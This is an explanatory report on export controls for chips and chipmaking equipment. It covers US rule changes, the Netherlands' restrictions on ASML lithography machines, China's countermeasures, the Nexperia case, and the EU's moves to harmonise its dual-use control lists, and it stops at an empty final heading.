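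### Washington loosens and tightens its own rules

The new administration at first tightened the controls on China. It added 42 Chinese entities to the Entity List in March 2025 and began requiring a licence for the H20. It also told makers of chip design software that they needed licences to sell to China.

The US government then eased some of these restrictions in return for concessions. In July BIS lifted the licence requirement for design software after China agreed to resume licensing exports of rare earth magnets to American companies. In August BIS approved sales to China of the H20 and of AMD's MI308, a rival AI chip, on terms that gave the US government 15 per cent of the proceeds. The Congressional Research Service questioned the legal authority for this payment, because the US Constitution forbids taxes on exports and a federal statute bars BIS from charging fees for licences.

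In December 2025 President Trump announced that Nvidia could also sell the more powerful H200 to approved Chinese customers. The US government continued to allow some sales of advanced Nvidia chips in 2026.

Supporters of such sales argue that they keep Chinese companies dependent on American technology, while critics say the sales fill gaps in China's own production. After the US approved H20 sales, the Chinese government raised security concerns about the chip.

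Chinese AI companies could use Nvidia chips in foreign data centres without importing them, and the withdrawal of the AI Diffusion Rule had ended an earlier plan to restrict this. In January 2026, however, the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act, a bill that would let BIS require licences for such use.

The reversals of 2025 made it harder for American officials to persuade Europeans to give up sales of chipmaking machines. In 2023 these officials had insisted that security came before trade, but in 2025 the US government lifted one control in exchange for magnets and took a share of the revenue from chips it had recently restricted. European ministers could reasonably object to ASML losing customers in China while Nvidia kept some of its own.

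Washington could reasonably allow some chip sales and still want strict controls on chipmaking tools, because a chip gives China a fixed amount of computing power, whereas a machine can produce chips for years and reduce China's need for foreign suppliers. But this argument does not explain the reversal on design software, which, like lithography machines, helps China develop its own chips.

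## How did the Netherlands come to restrict chipmaking machines for China?

The Netherlands restricted exports of chipmaking machines to China in several steps between 2019 and 2025. Washington pressed for most of them, but the Dutch government took each one under its own licensing powers. It first let ASML's licence to export an EUV machine lapse. In 2023 it put the most advanced immersion DUV machines on a national control list, and it extended the list in 2024 and 2025. It informed the European Commission but did not need its consent, and the EU took no common position on whether China should have these machines.

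### The EUV licence

In 2018 the Dutch government gave ASML a licence to sell an EUV machine, worth about $150 million, to a Chinese customer. Press reports identified the customer as SMIC, China's largest contract chipmaker, though ASML has never confirmed this. American officials then spent more than a year trying to stop the sale, according to Reuters' *Trump administration pressed Dutch hard to cancel China chip-equipment sale*.

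American officials first looked for a way to block the sale themselves. The US Commerce Department audited ASML's machine to see whether its American parts exceeded the 25 per cent de minimis threshold. The parts did not exceed it, according to one of Reuters' sources, so the officials had to persuade the Dutch government instead. Defence officials from the two countries met at the Dutch embassy in Washington in late 2018 and again in January 2019. On a visit to the Netherlands that June, Secretary of State Mike Pompeo urged Prime Minister Mark Rutte to stop the sale. On 18 July, during Rutte's visit to the White House, American officials gave him an intelligence report on what might follow if China acquired ASML's technology.

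ASML's licence had expired unused on 30 June. The Dutch government granted no new one in the next eight weeks, when it would normally have considered a renewal. The White House visit came after the expiry, so it could have influenced only the decision not to renew. In January 2020 the US ambassador confirmed that Washington wanted to discourage such exports, according to DutchNews.nl's *US ambassador confirms pressure to refuse ASML export licence for China* (2020). ASML was then still waiting for a decision on a new application, and it has never shipped an EUV machine to China.

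The American rules of 2019 probably did not cause the ban, given the failed audit, although Fortune (2024) attributed it to them. The Dutch could block the sale without a new law because EUV machines were already on the common EU control list (Annex I) and needed a licence. They also did not have to give reasons in public, and the foreign ministry declined to discuss individual cases. Immersion DUV machines were harder to stop because they were not on the list.

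### A Dutch policy on chip technology

On 18 December 2020 the Dutch cabinet adopted a special framework for exports of chip technology and informed parliament in confidence. Liesje Schreinemacher, the foreign trade minister, described it publicly two years later in a letter to parliament, the Dutch government's *Brief van de Minister voor Buitenlandse Handel en Ontwikkelingssamenwerking* (2022). Dutch officials normally assess whether dual-use goods might end up in weapons or be used to violate human rights. Schreinemacher wrote that this did not do justice to chips, which go into refrigerators and phones as well as military equipment. For chip technology, officials would therefore weigh three aims:

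- to keep Dutch goods out of undesirable uses, such as military ones;
- to avoid unwanted strategic dependencies;
- to preserve Dutch technological leadership and Western standards.

Only the first of these is a traditional purpose of export controls. Under the other two, an official could in principle object to a sale because the machine would help China build a rival industry, even if no army ever used the chips it made.

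The Dutch adopted the framework almost two years before the American chip rules of October 2022, which suggests that they had reasons of their own. This evidence is not very strong, because the cabinet wrote the framework after the American campaign over EUV and extended its controls to immersion DUV machines only after the American rules.

In the same letter, dated 1 December 2022, Schreinemacher said that the new American rules affected Dutch companies indirectly, through their American subsidiaries and staff. She wanted to remove uncertainty for these companies and to discuss with Washington any unforeseen effects on fair competition. She mentioned the Trade and Technology Council as one place for such talks. She would not disclose what other governments were asking for.

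### The understanding of January 2023

After October 2022, Washington needed the Netherlands and Japan to control exports of the machines that American companies did not make, and to stop their own firms from taking over sales that American firms had given up, according to CSIS's *Japan and the Netherlands Announce Plans for New Export Controls*.

The three governments finished their talks in Washington on 27 January 2023. According to Bloomberg's *Biden Wins Deal With Netherlands, Japan on China Chip Export Limit* (2023), the Netherlands agreed to stop ASML from selling China at least some immersion machines, and Japan agreed to set similar limits for Nikon. The governments planned no public announcement. Asked about the talks that day, Rutte said that if they led to anything, "it is questionable if this will be made very visible".

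ASML, the company with the most at stake, said the next day that it understood governments had taken steps towards an agreement, and that turning it into law would take time. ASML (2023) added that its business in China was mainly in older types of chip. Its chief executive, Peter Wennink, had warned earlier that week that China would develop the technology itself if it could not import it. An American official soon acknowledged the deal, according to Silicon UK's *US Official Confirms Japan, Netherlands Joined US China Chip Sanctions*.

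The three governments published no text of their deal, so outsiders cannot tell whether the Dutch later did less than they had promised, as some in Washington believe, or the Americans later asked for more. By contrast, the allies had published their Russia rules at once a year earlier and named each other as partners. CSIS thought the Dutch and Japanese probably kept quiet about the deal, and about China, to make Chinese retaliation less likely.

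### The letter of 8 March 2023

Schreinemacher announced the new controls in another letter to parliament, the Dutch government's *Brief van de Minister voor Buitenlandse Handel en Ontwikkelingssamenwerking* (2023). She wrote that chipmaking technology had advanced so far that existing controls were no longer enough for national and international security, and that talks with "international partners" had led to the same conclusion. The new controls would cover a few specific technologies, including deposition (laying thin films of material on a wafer) and the most advanced immersion DUV lithography. She did not mention the United States, Japan or China. She repeated the three aims of the 2020 framework but left out the phrase about Western standards.

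In her letter, Schreinemacher also explained why the Netherlands acted alone. The government preferred a multilateral control through the Wassenaar Arrangement because it would be more effective, but she thought agreement there was unlikely because Russia could block it. The cabinet considered the matter too urgent to wait, so it decided to set up a national control list under Article 9 of the Dual-Use Regulation while also proposing a control in Wassenaar.

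The Dutch government had been in intensive contact with the Commission and other member states to explain the controls and win support for them, and it planned to continue for several months. Schreinemacher doubted that many member states would soon use Article 10 to apply the Dutch list to their own exporters. No government had used the procedure before, and few countries have the listed equipment, so most had no direct reason to require a licence for it.

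A debate among 27 governments might also have reopened the terms that the Dutch had just negotiated in secret with Washington and Tokyo. That would have been a good reason to avoid one, though Schreinemacher did not give it.

In written answers to the Tweede Kamer, the Dutch lower house, the minister said that the government wanted to avoid disrupting the supply of more common chip technology, but would consider further controls if exports of it turned out to harm security. In September 2024, the government extended controls to two older ASML models.

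### What the Dutch list covers

Schreinemacher signed the order on 23 June 2023. The government published it on 30 June, and it took effect on 1 September. The Dutch government's *Regeling geavanceerde productieapparatuur voor halfgeleiders* (2023) bans unlicensed exports of the listed items from the Netherlands. It covers six kinds of product, their specially designed parts and software, and the technology needed to develop, make or use them.

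| Item | Main technical limits | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| EUV pellicles | None stated | Thin films that keep particles off the mask |
| Equipment for making EUV pellicles | None stated | Production of those films |
| Lithography machines | Wavelength below 193 nm; or features of 45 nm or less and an overlay of 1.50 nm or less | Printing circuit patterns |
| Atomic layer deposition equipment | Deposits titanium aluminium carbide with a work function above 4.0 electronvolts | Adding the metal that sets a transistor's switching voltage |
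| Epitaxy equipment | Several chambers under vacuum or inert gas; works at 685 °C or below | Growing crystalline silicon or silicon-germanium |
| Plasma deposition equipment | Fills gaps narrower than 25 nm without voids | Insulating the wires inside a chip |

A deep ultraviolet lithography machine has to meet both the feature-size test and the overlay test. The order calculates the smallest feature with the same kind of formula as the one for line width, but sets k at 0.25, the theoretical minimum for a single exposure:

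smallest feature = 0.25 × wavelength ÷ numerical aperture

An immersion machine with a wavelength of 193 nanometres and an aperture of 1.35 can print features of about 36 nanometres, well within the limit of 45. In a dry machine using the same light, the light reaches the wafer through air, which limits the aperture to 1 and the smallest feature to about 48 nanometres. The test therefore separates immersion machines from dry ones.

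The overlay test separates newer immersion machines from older ones. Overlay measures how accurately a machine places a new pattern on top of one it has already printed. It matters most when a factory exposes the same layer several times, because each misalignment can ruin the chip. A machine with an overlay of 1.4 nanometres would need a licence, while one with an overlay of 1.6 would not, even if both could print lines of the same width.

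The order applied to the TWINSCAN NXT:2000i and later immersion models. ASML's *Statement regarding Dutch government's export control regulations announcement* (2023) said that the Dutch government controlled none of the company's other systems except EUV. The older NXT:1970i and NXT:1980i therefore did not need a Dutch export license. Bits&Chips' *Dutch export limits announced, ASM affected as well* noted that the order's entries on deposition equipment affected a second Dutch toolmaker, ASM. It also cited a Reuters report that the Americans were not satisfied with the restrictions.

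The order names no country and requires a licence for sales to every destination outside the EU, including Taiwan and the United States as well as China. *Government publishes additional export measures for advanced semiconductor manufacturing equipment* (2023), the Dutch government's English announcement, calls the measure "country-neutral". Officials distinguish between countries when they decide on licences, and Bits&Chips reported that they were expected to refuse those for China. The neutral wording is therefore partly diplomatic, but it also legally allows the government to approve a sale to a Chinese factory without changing the order.

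The government's justification for the order was narrower than the policy behind it. Because the government relied on the public security ground in Article 9, its official explanation focused on advanced weapons and the need to know who would use a machine. It also cited significant long-term security interests of the Netherlands and its allies, but not the preservation of Dutch technological leadership. CSIS suggested that the government was using "public security" to cover the wider strategic aims in the March letter as well.

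The government expected little paperwork, with 24 applications at the start and about 20 a year after that, because very few Dutch companies made the equipment. It put the yearly cost to business at no more than €54,000. ASML said that the plans of March 2023, and then the order itself, would not materially affect its financial outlook (*Statement regarding additional export controls*, 2023). Schreinemacher could therefore give Washington much of what it wanted on lithography without immediately harming the country's most valuable company.

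### How American law reached the older machines

In October 2023 the United States began restricting exports of two machines that the Dutch had left out, the NXT:1970i and NXT:1980i. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Export Controls on Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2023) created a category for immersion machines with an overlay above 1.50 nanometres, where the Dutch list stopped, and up to 2.4 nanometres.

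For this category BIS cut the de minimis threshold from 25 per cent to zero. Suppose that an older immersion machine costs $60 million and contains controlled American parts worth $3 million, or 5 per cent of the price. Under the ordinary rule, ASML could sell it without a US licence. Under the new rule, ASML would need a licence even if the machine contained only one controlled part. The change allowed the US to avoid the obstacle it had met in 2019, when it audited the EUV machine.

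The rule applied only if the machine would be used to develop or make advanced chips, so ASML could still supply factories that produced older types. After talks with the US government, ASML said in its *Statement regarding partial revocation export license* (2024) that the rule affected a limited number of advanced factories. BIS also waived the zero threshold for machines exported from a country that had put them on its own control list. Japan had listed comparable machines in July 2023, but the Netherlands had not, so the rule applied to ASML from 17 November 2023.

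This waiver worked much like the Russia Exclusions List, except that the allies had their Russia exemption from the first day. Here, the Dutch negotiated and legislated first, and the United States then extended its own law to machines the Dutch had chosen not to restrict.

BIS said it was acting in anticipation of a decision by the Wassenaar Arrangement. That decision was unlikely, because Russia could veto it and the rule also restricted exports of the machines to Russia.

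At about the same time, around the end of 2023, the Dutch government partly withdrew ASML's licence to ship two of the newer machines, the NXT:2050i and NXT:2100i, in 2023. ASML said on 1 January 2024 that the withdrawal affected a small number of customers in China. The June order expressly allows the minister to withdraw a licence for reasons of foreign and security policy, even if the exporter has done nothing wrong.

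### The Dutch take back the older machines

For almost a year, ASML needed permission from the Dutch government to export its newer immersion machines and from the US government for some sales of its older ones. Sterling's Reuters report, *Dutch government retakes export control over two ASML tools from US*, says the company struggled to keep up with the separate requirements and members of the Dutch parliament asked what had become of the country's sovereignty.

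On 6 September 2024 Reinette Klever, Schreinemacher's successor, announced that the Netherlands would license exports of the two older models itself from the next day. The US had updated its export rules on 5 September, and the Dutch used the American wording for lithography. Because the machines were now on a national control list, ASML could apply to the Dutch government for licences instead of the American one, a change that ASML (2024) attributed to the waiver in the US regulations.

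| ASML machines | From September 2023 | From November 2023 | From 7 September 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EUV | Dutch licence | Dutch licence | Dutch licence |
| NXT:2000i and later immersion models | Dutch licence | Dutch licence | Dutch licence |
| NXT:1970i and NXT:1980i | No Dutch licence | US licence for use in advanced chipmaking | Dutch licence for any export outside the EU |

The Dutch requirement was broader on paper than the American one it replaced, because it applied to every destination outside the EU, whatever kind of chip the buyer made. Klever's ministry stressed in *The Netherlands expands export control measure for advanced semiconductor manufacturing equipment* (2024) that officials would judge each application separately and that the measure was "not an export ban".

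Klever justified the decision by saying that technological advances had made these exports more dangerous. This had some basis, since SMIC and other Chinese companies had produced advanced chips by exposing wafers many times on DUV machines. ASML's chief executive, Christophe Fouquet, said that week that Chinese factories could reach the 7-, 5- and eventually 3-nanometre generations this way, although more of the chips would be defective with each generation and the process would not be profitable. But the same machines had been under American export controls for ten months, so a new security assessment can hardly have been the only reason. Sterling described the decision as a practical step that should ease tension between the two governments.

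The Netherlands regained the right to decide on licences, while the US kept a restriction on the machines. The waiver required the Dutch to put the item on their control list, but they could legally have approved a sale that BIS would have refused. If they had done so openly, the US might well have changed the waiver.

In January 2025 Klever announced another extension, which took effect that April and covered certain equipment for measuring and inspecting wafers. Factories need this equipment to find defects and to check that one layer lines up with the next. According to the Dutch government's *Klever* (2025), the extension covered only a very limited number of technologies and was the second amendment to the measure of September 2023. A separate Dutch order of October 2024 restricted certain other dual-use goods and is included in Global Trade Alert's (2023) running list of measures.

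A week after Klever's announcement, the Dutch prime minister, Dick Schoof, said that "the Biden administration pushed very hard" and that he expected the Trump administration to do the same, according to Bloomberg's *Trump to Push Hard on ASML Export Controls, Dutch Premier Says* (2025). He also said that the Netherlands and the United States were "aligned" on China.

The American and Dutch governments still differed over machines that Chinese factories already owned. Lithography machines need constant maintenance and new parts, so a ban on servicing could gradually disable equipment that ASML sold before the controls. Fortune reported in April 2024 that the Biden administration was urging the Dutch to order such a ban. The Dutch did not impose one, and their companies could still service machines in advanced Chinese factories in 2026, according to ChinaTalk's *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip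 Controls?*. By then, the Dutch foreign ministry had become much blunter about American rules that apply abroad, calling them "unacceptable between partners" (Stanciuc 2026, *Netherlands calls US bid to curb ASML exports unacceptable*).

### Did other member states apply the Dutch list?

The European Commission published its first compilation of national control lists on 20 October 2023. Three months later it reported that a majority of member states were using it or planned to. Most of them did so through individual, confidential notices to exporters rather than a public rule.

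It is therefore hard to tell how widely member states applied the Dutch list. A German company selling a listed machine might receive a notice from its authority, while a competitor unknown to the authority would not. Some member states could not publish controls taken over from another country because their national law did not allow it, and others had no legal basis for a national list of their own.

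This gap made little difference for new lithography machines, since ASML exports them from the Netherlands. It mattered more for used machines and for deposition equipment, which more companies make. The Commission complained that governments did not have to consult each other before adopting a list, even though China might retaliate against several of them or against the EU as a whole. The Dutch had explained their plans beforehand, which the law did not require, but by then they had already reached their understanding with the US and Japan.

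### Japan's version

Japan adopted its controls on 23 May 2023, and they took effect in July. They covered 23 types of equipment, including machines for lithography, deposition, etching, cleaning, heat treatment and inspecting masks. The list was much broader than the Dutch one and reflected what companies such as Tokyo Electron, Nikon and Screen make. Like the Dutch, the Japanese required licences for all destinations. The trade minister, Yasutoshi Nishimura, said that Japan did "not have one particular country in mind". Japan's controls, like Europe's, largely follow Wassenaar, but its foreign trade law allowed the government to act for the sake of international peace and security. Unlike the Netherlands, Japan had no body like the European Commission to inform and no single-market partners that might leave the same machine uncontrolled.

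### How China responded

China first responded with warnings. Its ambassador in The Hague, Tan Jian, told the Dutch newspaper Het Financieele Dagblad, in an interview published on 20 March 2023, that the Dutch controls would have consequences and that "China won't just swallow this". He would not speculate about countermeasures. Parliament asked the government for a reaction. In *Brief van de Minister voor Buitenlandse Handel en Ontwikkelingssamenwerking*, Schreinemacher (2023) replied that the ambassador's words were his own responsibility. She noted that trade between the two countries was worth €73 billion in 2021 and said that the Dutch were discussing the measures directly with China.

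China also turned to the World Trade Organization, where it requested consultations with the US in December 2022, arguing that the American chip rules were a disguised restriction on trade. In April 2023 it urged the Netherlands, Japan and the US to formally notify the organization of their joint plans. That would have been awkward for the Dutch and Japanese, who had not admitted to having a joint plan.

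On 3 July 2023, three days after the Netherlands published its order, China imposed export licensing requirements on gallium and germanium, citing national security as the Netherlands had. China dominates production of both metals, which are used in specialised chips, fibre optics and infrared equipment. The timing suggests that China was responding to the Dutch and Japanese measures, but it had also been in dispute with the US for months, and the European Commission listed the controls without calling them retaliation. China added controls on advanced drones and graphite later that year. Chipmakers and other manufacturers throughout Europe use the two metals, so the licensing rules also affected companies in countries that had taken no part in the Dutch decision.

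### Nexperia and the rule on affiliates

In 2025 Nexperia, a chip company based in Nijmegen, was caught between the United States and China. It makes simple, cheap chips that carmakers use in very large numbers, not advanced chips or chipmaking machines. Its Chinese owner, Wingtech, had been on the BIS Entity List since December 2024, but the listing did not automatically cover Nexperia because it was a separate company.

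The Affiliates Rule, with its 50 per cent ownership test, changed this on 29 September 2025 by requiring suppliers to get a licence to sell goods under US jurisdiction to Nexperia. The next day, the Dutch economy minister, Vincent Karremans, invoked the Goods Availability Act, a 1952 law that no government had used before. It allowed him to block or reverse important company decisions while production continued. An Amsterdam court also suspended Nexperia's chief executive, Wingtech's founder Zhang Xuezheng.

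Karremans said he acted because of serious failings in how the company was run and a danger that its technology and production would leave Europe. He denied acting on American orders, but court documents showed that US officials had told the Dutch in June that Nexperia would probably have to replace its Chinese chief executive to get an exemption from the planned rule. Both explanations can be true, since a government already worried about the management had another reason to intervene once American restrictions threatened the company's supplies.

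On 4 October China barred Nexperia from exporting goods from its Chinese operations. The company made many of its wafers in Europe but sent most of them to China, where workers cut them into chips and packaged them. Carmakers soon warned of shortages, and Honda cut production in North America. Schreinemacher's 2023 controls had led mainly to threats and licensing rules for two metals, whereas the Nexperia ban stopped supplies that factories needed within weeks.

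The US and China settled much of the dispute between themselves. After Presidents Trump and Xi Jinping met on 30 October, the US agreed to suspend the Affiliates Rule for a year from 10 November, and China began to exempt some civilian exports of Nexperia chips from its ban. Karremans suspended his order on 19 November. Nexperia's Dutch and Chinese operations remained in conflict, so the political settlement did not fully restore the supply of chips.

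The suspension was due to end in November 2026. The rule would then extend Wingtech's restrictions to Nexperia again for as long as Wingtech owned at least half of it, unless BIS granted an exemption. Washington had set that date as part of its truce with Beijing, and neither the Dutch government nor the European Commission had a say in it.

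## What did the Commission's 2024 white paper propose, and what came of it?

In January 2024 the European Commission proposed four changes to make export controls more uniform across the EU. The most important one largely succeeded. In 2025 all 27 governments accepted controls on quantum and chipmaking items that the multilateral regimes had been unable to agree on, and the Commission added them to the common EU list. The Commission also issued a recommendation on national control lists, which governments are free to ignore. Governments preferred an existing working party to the new political forum the Commission wanted. The Commission had also proposed to bring forward its review of the Dual-Use Regulation, but began it more than a year later than planned. National governments still decide on licences and can still adopt controls alone.

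### Why the Commission wanted changes

The Commission published the white paper on 24 January 2024 with four other measures on economic security. It immediately proposed a new law on foreign investment. For export controls, it wanted only to stimulate "discussions and action" and promised to respect "Member States' prerogatives", according to the European Commission's *Commission proposes new initiatives to strengthen economic security* (2024).

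Its argument was that Russia was obstructing the regimes and the EU could add almost no common controls without them, so governments that considered a technology dangerous had started to act individually. The European Commission gave four examples from 2023:

- Spain published a national control list on 31 May. It covered quantum computing, additive manufacturing (industrial 3D printing) and other emerging technologies, for reasons of public security.
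- The Netherlands adopted its list of chipmaking equipment on 23 June.
- Lithuania banned exports of goods under a list of customs codes on 28 June. They included aircraft engines, machinery, and measuring and electronic devices. The government wanted to limit the ability of foreign states to wage war on Ukraine, and it amended the list that November.
- Finland opened a public consultation on 10 November about a draft list that included integrated circuits, quantum computers and additive manufacturing equipment.

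The Lithuanian measure was closer to the sanctions on Russia than to the other three measures, which dealt with new technology. But all four governments used or planned to use national powers, and the Commission expected more governments to do so while the regimes were deadlocked.

The Commission also argued that a government acting alone was easy to pressure. Allies might ask a country with an important technology to copy controls designed around their own security interests, and the countries targeted by those controls might threaten to retaliate. This closely matches the Dutch experience with Washington and Beijing, although the Commission did not mention the Netherlands at this point. The Commission thought a joint position would give member states "the stronger negotiating hand" that comes with the size of the single market.

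Other member states could also bear the consequences of a national decision. If China retaliated against one country's export controls to get them changed, the EU as a whole would have to respond under its Anti-Coercion Instrument, a law against economic blackmail by foreign governments. Yet the other 26 governments would have had no say in those controls.

The Commission had an interest in this conclusion, since common controls would give it a larger role. Its best evidence was the sanctions imposed on Russia after the invasion of Ukraine, which it said had confirmed that export restrictions could protect the EU if governments imposed them quickly, uniformly and together with partners. It acknowledged that sanctions have a different legal basis and decision-making rules from export controls. The 27 member states' joint action on Russia therefore doesn't prove that they would agree about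 China.

### What was wrong with the existing coordination?

Articles 9 and 10 of the Dual-Use Regulation already let governments apply each other's published lists. The first compilation, in October 2023, contained only two of the three lists governments had notified by the time of the white paper. The Commission nevertheless thought this first trial had exposed four weaknesses.

Governments did not have to consult anyone before adopting a list, so they might overlook its effect on suppliers and customers elsewhere in the EU. Yet other governments could later rely on the same list.

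After publishing a rule, a government could not know which others had followed its example, because they had to report only the exports they refused. Most governments preferred confidential notices to public rules, but the notices could also mean a lot of work for officials.

National law prevented some governments from adopting another country's controls publicly, so no public source showed which national controls applied in which member state.

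The remaining weakness was "forum shopping", in which a company avoids a control by moving the sale to a country without it. In the Commission's example, a Spanish exporter that cannot send its dual-use products from Spain to a country outside the EU sells them to customers in a member state with no similar control, and the goods then leave the EU legally from there. Spain's control list does not stop the first sale because it applies to exports from the EU, not to trade within the single market.

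As with a Dutch machine sent through Hamburg, requiring a licence for the first sale would help only if the exporter knew the goods would leave the EU. The Commission presented forum shopping as a risk but cited no cases, so it is hard to say how common it was.

Forum shopping may do harm even if few companies try it. A Spanish company that obeys a national control loses orders to competitors in countries without one, and the foreign buyer may get the goods anyway. The Commission warned that commercial worries could deter governments from adopting controls.

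### The four proposals

The most important proposal was to add the blocked items to Annex I, the EU's common control list. The Commission would add only items that EU governments had supported in the regimes but that certain members, particularly Russia, had blocked. Every member state would then have to require a licence for them from the same day, under a public rule in all the EU's official languages.

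The Commission saw two legal routes:

- Under ordinary legislation, it would propose an update of Annex I, and the Parliament and the Council would adopt it jointly.
- Under a delegated act, it would amend the list itself. This is quicker, but any addition must reflect international commitments that the member states have accepted. The Commission said it could consider this route if governments confirmed that they had taken on such commitments.

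The ordinary legislative procedure does not require unanimity in the Council, so a proposal could have passed even if one or two governments were reluctant. The delegated act needed less legislative work but much broader agreement beforehand.

The second proposal was a forum where senior officials from the Commission and the member states would work out common positions and prepare international action. Member states did not coordinate their views on new controls before meetings of the export control regimes, so the 26 EU countries in the Wassenaar Arrangement could each take a different position there.

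The Commission promised a recommendation on national lists before the end of its term in 2024. Governments would notify each other and the Commission before adopting a list. Other governments could comment if the list was likely to affect their public security. The Commission could comment or issue an opinion if a list affected the security of several member states or the "Union's interest", which included the interests of companies elsewhere in the supply chain.

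Finally, the Commission wanted to evaluate the Dual-Use Regulation sooner. The law scheduled the evaluation for 2026 to 2028, and the Commission moved it to the first quarter of 2025, with a study in 2024 to prepare for it.

In its analysis, the Commission also asked whether the EU needed a new legal provision for introducing common controls quickly, without waiting for the regimes or going through the ordinary legislative procedure each time. This idea was more ambitious than the Commission's four proposals, and it was not included among them. It would have changed the balance of power more than anything else in the white paper.

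### How governments, industry and Parliament reacted

Member states responded in conclusions that the Council adopted on 30 May 2024. Agence Europe (2024) reported that they considered it "unsuitable", given their international commitments, to add products to a list based on the multilateral regimes. They had some reason for concern, because if the EU regularly added items that the regimes had rejected, other countries might put less effort into reaching agreement there, and exporters outside Europe could still sell the same goods.

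The Council of the EU asked the Commission to do further analysis together with the member states. It responded to the proposed forum by pointing to its own Working Party on Dual Use Goods as "the designated policy forum" for discussing dual-use export controls within the Council. The working party consists mainly of specialists, whereas the Commission had wanted a more senior and political body.

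These replies reflected an older objection that licensing is a matter of national security and so belongs to national governments. A government may have intelligence about a Chinese buyer that it does not want to share with 26 others, and it will have to answer to its own voters if a machine ends up in a weapons factory. But the objection is stronger for decisions on individual licences than for a common control list. The *Werner* judgment had already made export restrictions a matter of EU trade policy. A common list would also leave each government free to refuse a licence, so it would mainly limit a government's freedom to leave a listed item uncontrolled.

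Industry wanted more uniform rules but not necessarily more of them. The public consultation ran for three months and drew only 23 replies. *On the reform of European export controls* (2024), from the German digital industry association Bitkom, welcomed the attempt to harmonise controls. The European association DIGITALEUROPE wanted governments to remove existing controls where possible. Its *Contribution to public consultation on white paper on export controls* (2024) argued that controls on technologies already available worldwide would be ineffective. It also called for expert groups with industry members to help set the criteria for controls, and for one EU-wide list of excluded parties and countries.

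AmCham EU, which represents American companies in Europe, praised the work of the Trade and Technology Council's export control group but wanted more progress on transfers of software and technology. Both often cross borders by download or email, so they can be harder to control than physical goods.

Defence companies were more protective of national powers. In a statement published by the Swedish industry association SOFF, they asked governments to apply the existing Regulation fully before considering any revision. They supported better coordination but wanted member states to keep their own seats in the regimes. They also restated that governments alone are responsible for weapons exports, although the white paper covered only dual-use goods.

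The European Parliament went much further than the governments. Its June 2026 resolution, *Role of trade in strengthening the EU's economic security*, described the existing framework as a "patchwork" of national policies that was neither fast nor consistent enough. It called for an urgent revision of the Dual-Use Regulation, a harmonised regime at EU level, and a new Commission unit with the authority to enforce export controls, which is now the job of national authorities. The resolution is not binding, and only the Commission can propose the law Parliament wants.

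### A recommendation without obligations

The Commission had promised its recommendation on national lists for the summer of 2024 but did not adopt it until 8 April 2025. Foreign ministers approved the annex, which contains all the practical advice, on 14 April.

The Council of the EU's *Annex to the Commission Recommendation on coordination of national control lists* (2025) recommends that a government planning a list tell the others about the risk it has identified, keep them informed of progress, send them a written draft and consider any comments. Governments that want to control similar items should design their lists together and, if possible, adopt them at the same time. After adoption, they should exchange information about how the controls are working, including any measures under Article 10.

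As a recommendation, the European Commission's *Recomendación (UE) 2025/683 de la Comisión* (2025) is not binding, and eight of its 15 points also include the phrase "on a voluntary basis". Its introductory text expressly preserves the right of member states to adopt their own lists under national procedures. The Council's working party can discuss a draft list only if the government preparing it asks. In the white paper, the Commission had wanted to issue opinions on behalf of the wider EU interest, but the final text allows it only to make "relevant comments".

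The annex also advises governments to write their lists using objective technical limits and identification codes like those of the regimes. The Dutch order already came close to this model because it defined lithography machines by wavelength and overlay. Lithuania's list of customs codes did not, since one code can cover both harmless and sensitive versions of a product. A common format would make it easier for other governments to copy a list and for the Commission to move its entries into Annex I later.

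The European Commission's *EU bolsters economic security with Recommendation on export controls* (2025) presented the new procedure as a step towards "a unified stance". This is optimistic, because a government can follow the whole procedure and still adopt a list that all the others oppose. Agence Europe's *European Commission publishes its recommendation on coordination of national export control lists* (2025) noted more matter-of-factly that the subject was still up to the member states.

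The procedure may still help with the second weakness, a government's uncertainty about who has followed its list. According to the European Commission's *Report on the implementation of Regulation (EU) 2021/821* (2026), governments can now use their shared database to notify the Commission when they impose a licence requirement under Article 10 and, if they choose, to tell each other how they apply Articles 9 and 10. These exchanges are between officials, so a company still cannot look up every control that applies to its product in another member state.

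### How the blocked items reached Annex I

Within a year of calling the idea unsuitable, the governments had accepted the Commission's main proposal, though in a form that protected their role.

Member states discussed the proposal several times in the Council's working party. According to the Council of the European Union, the agenda item was called "Uniform controls in the EU – Commission Delegated Act" by 17 December 2024, so by then they were considering a delegated act as well as ordinary legislation. The commitments that all 27 accepted in May 2025 gave the Commission the legal grounds it needed for one.

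This answered much of the governments' earlier objection. In 2024 they had worried that the EU list would not match their international commitments, and they removed the mismatch by making new commitments. They also avoided the risk of being outvoted under ordinary legislation.

The Commission adopted Delegated Regulation 2025/2003 on 8 September 2025, and it entered into force on 15 November. Hogan Lovells noted that this was the first annual update to include items of this kind. When explaining the update, the Commission referred to the white paper and its aim of "simultaneous uniform public controls" in all 27 member states.

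The previous year's update shows how much the change mattered. In 2024 the Commission could add only what the regimes had agreed in 2023, and the new entries concerned nuclear equipment, toxins, chemical precursors and noise reduction equipment. The 2025 update covered several of the technologies that member states had been trying to control alone. ChemRadar's *Update to the EU Control List of Dual-Use Items* lists among the quantum additions:

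- quantum computers;
- electronic components designed to work at cryogenic (extremely low) temperatures;
- parametric amplifiers, which strengthen very weak signals;
- cryogenic cooling systems;
- cryogenic wafer probers, which test chips at these temperatures.

Many types of quantum computer work only within a fraction of a degree of absolute zero, so controls on coolers and amplifiers can slow a country that wants to build its own. The chip-related additions included equipment for atomic layer deposition, as well as equipment and materials for epitaxy. The Dutch list had covered both kinds of equipment since 2023. The technical limits in Annex I may differ from those in the national lists, but the subjects clearly overlap.

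| Technology | National measure in 2023 | Later addition to Annex I |
|---|---|---|
| Quantum computing | Spain; Finnish draft | Quantum computers and cryogenic equipment, 2025 |
| Additive manufacturing | Spain; Finnish draft | Machines and related materials, 2025 |
| Chipmaking equipment | Netherlands | Atomic layer deposition and epitaxy equipment, 2025 |
| Integrated circuits | Finnish draft | Advanced computing chips and electronic assemblies, 2025 |

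According to Mondaq, the update also brought the EU closer to the United States, which had already introduced many of these controls. The EU adopted similar entries through its own procedure rather than through a joint measure. They apply to exports in general, and each member state still decides whether a Chinese buyer gets a licence.

If the Spanish exporter sells one of the quantum items now in Annex I, the change closes most of the loophole, because the Portuguese customer also needs a licence to send the product out of the EU. The Portuguese authorities would have to review the sale, though they might judge the final buyer more leniently than Spain and approve it.

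The method depends on a power that Parliament and the Council gave the Commission for five years from 9 September 2021. By December 2025 the Commission had used it seven times, six times to update the list of items and once to remove Russia from the EU's general export licences, according to the European Commission's *Report on the delegation of power to adopt delegated acts* (2026). In July 2026 the Commission asked for a tacit extension of five more years, which would not require a new law.

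### No new forum and a late evaluation

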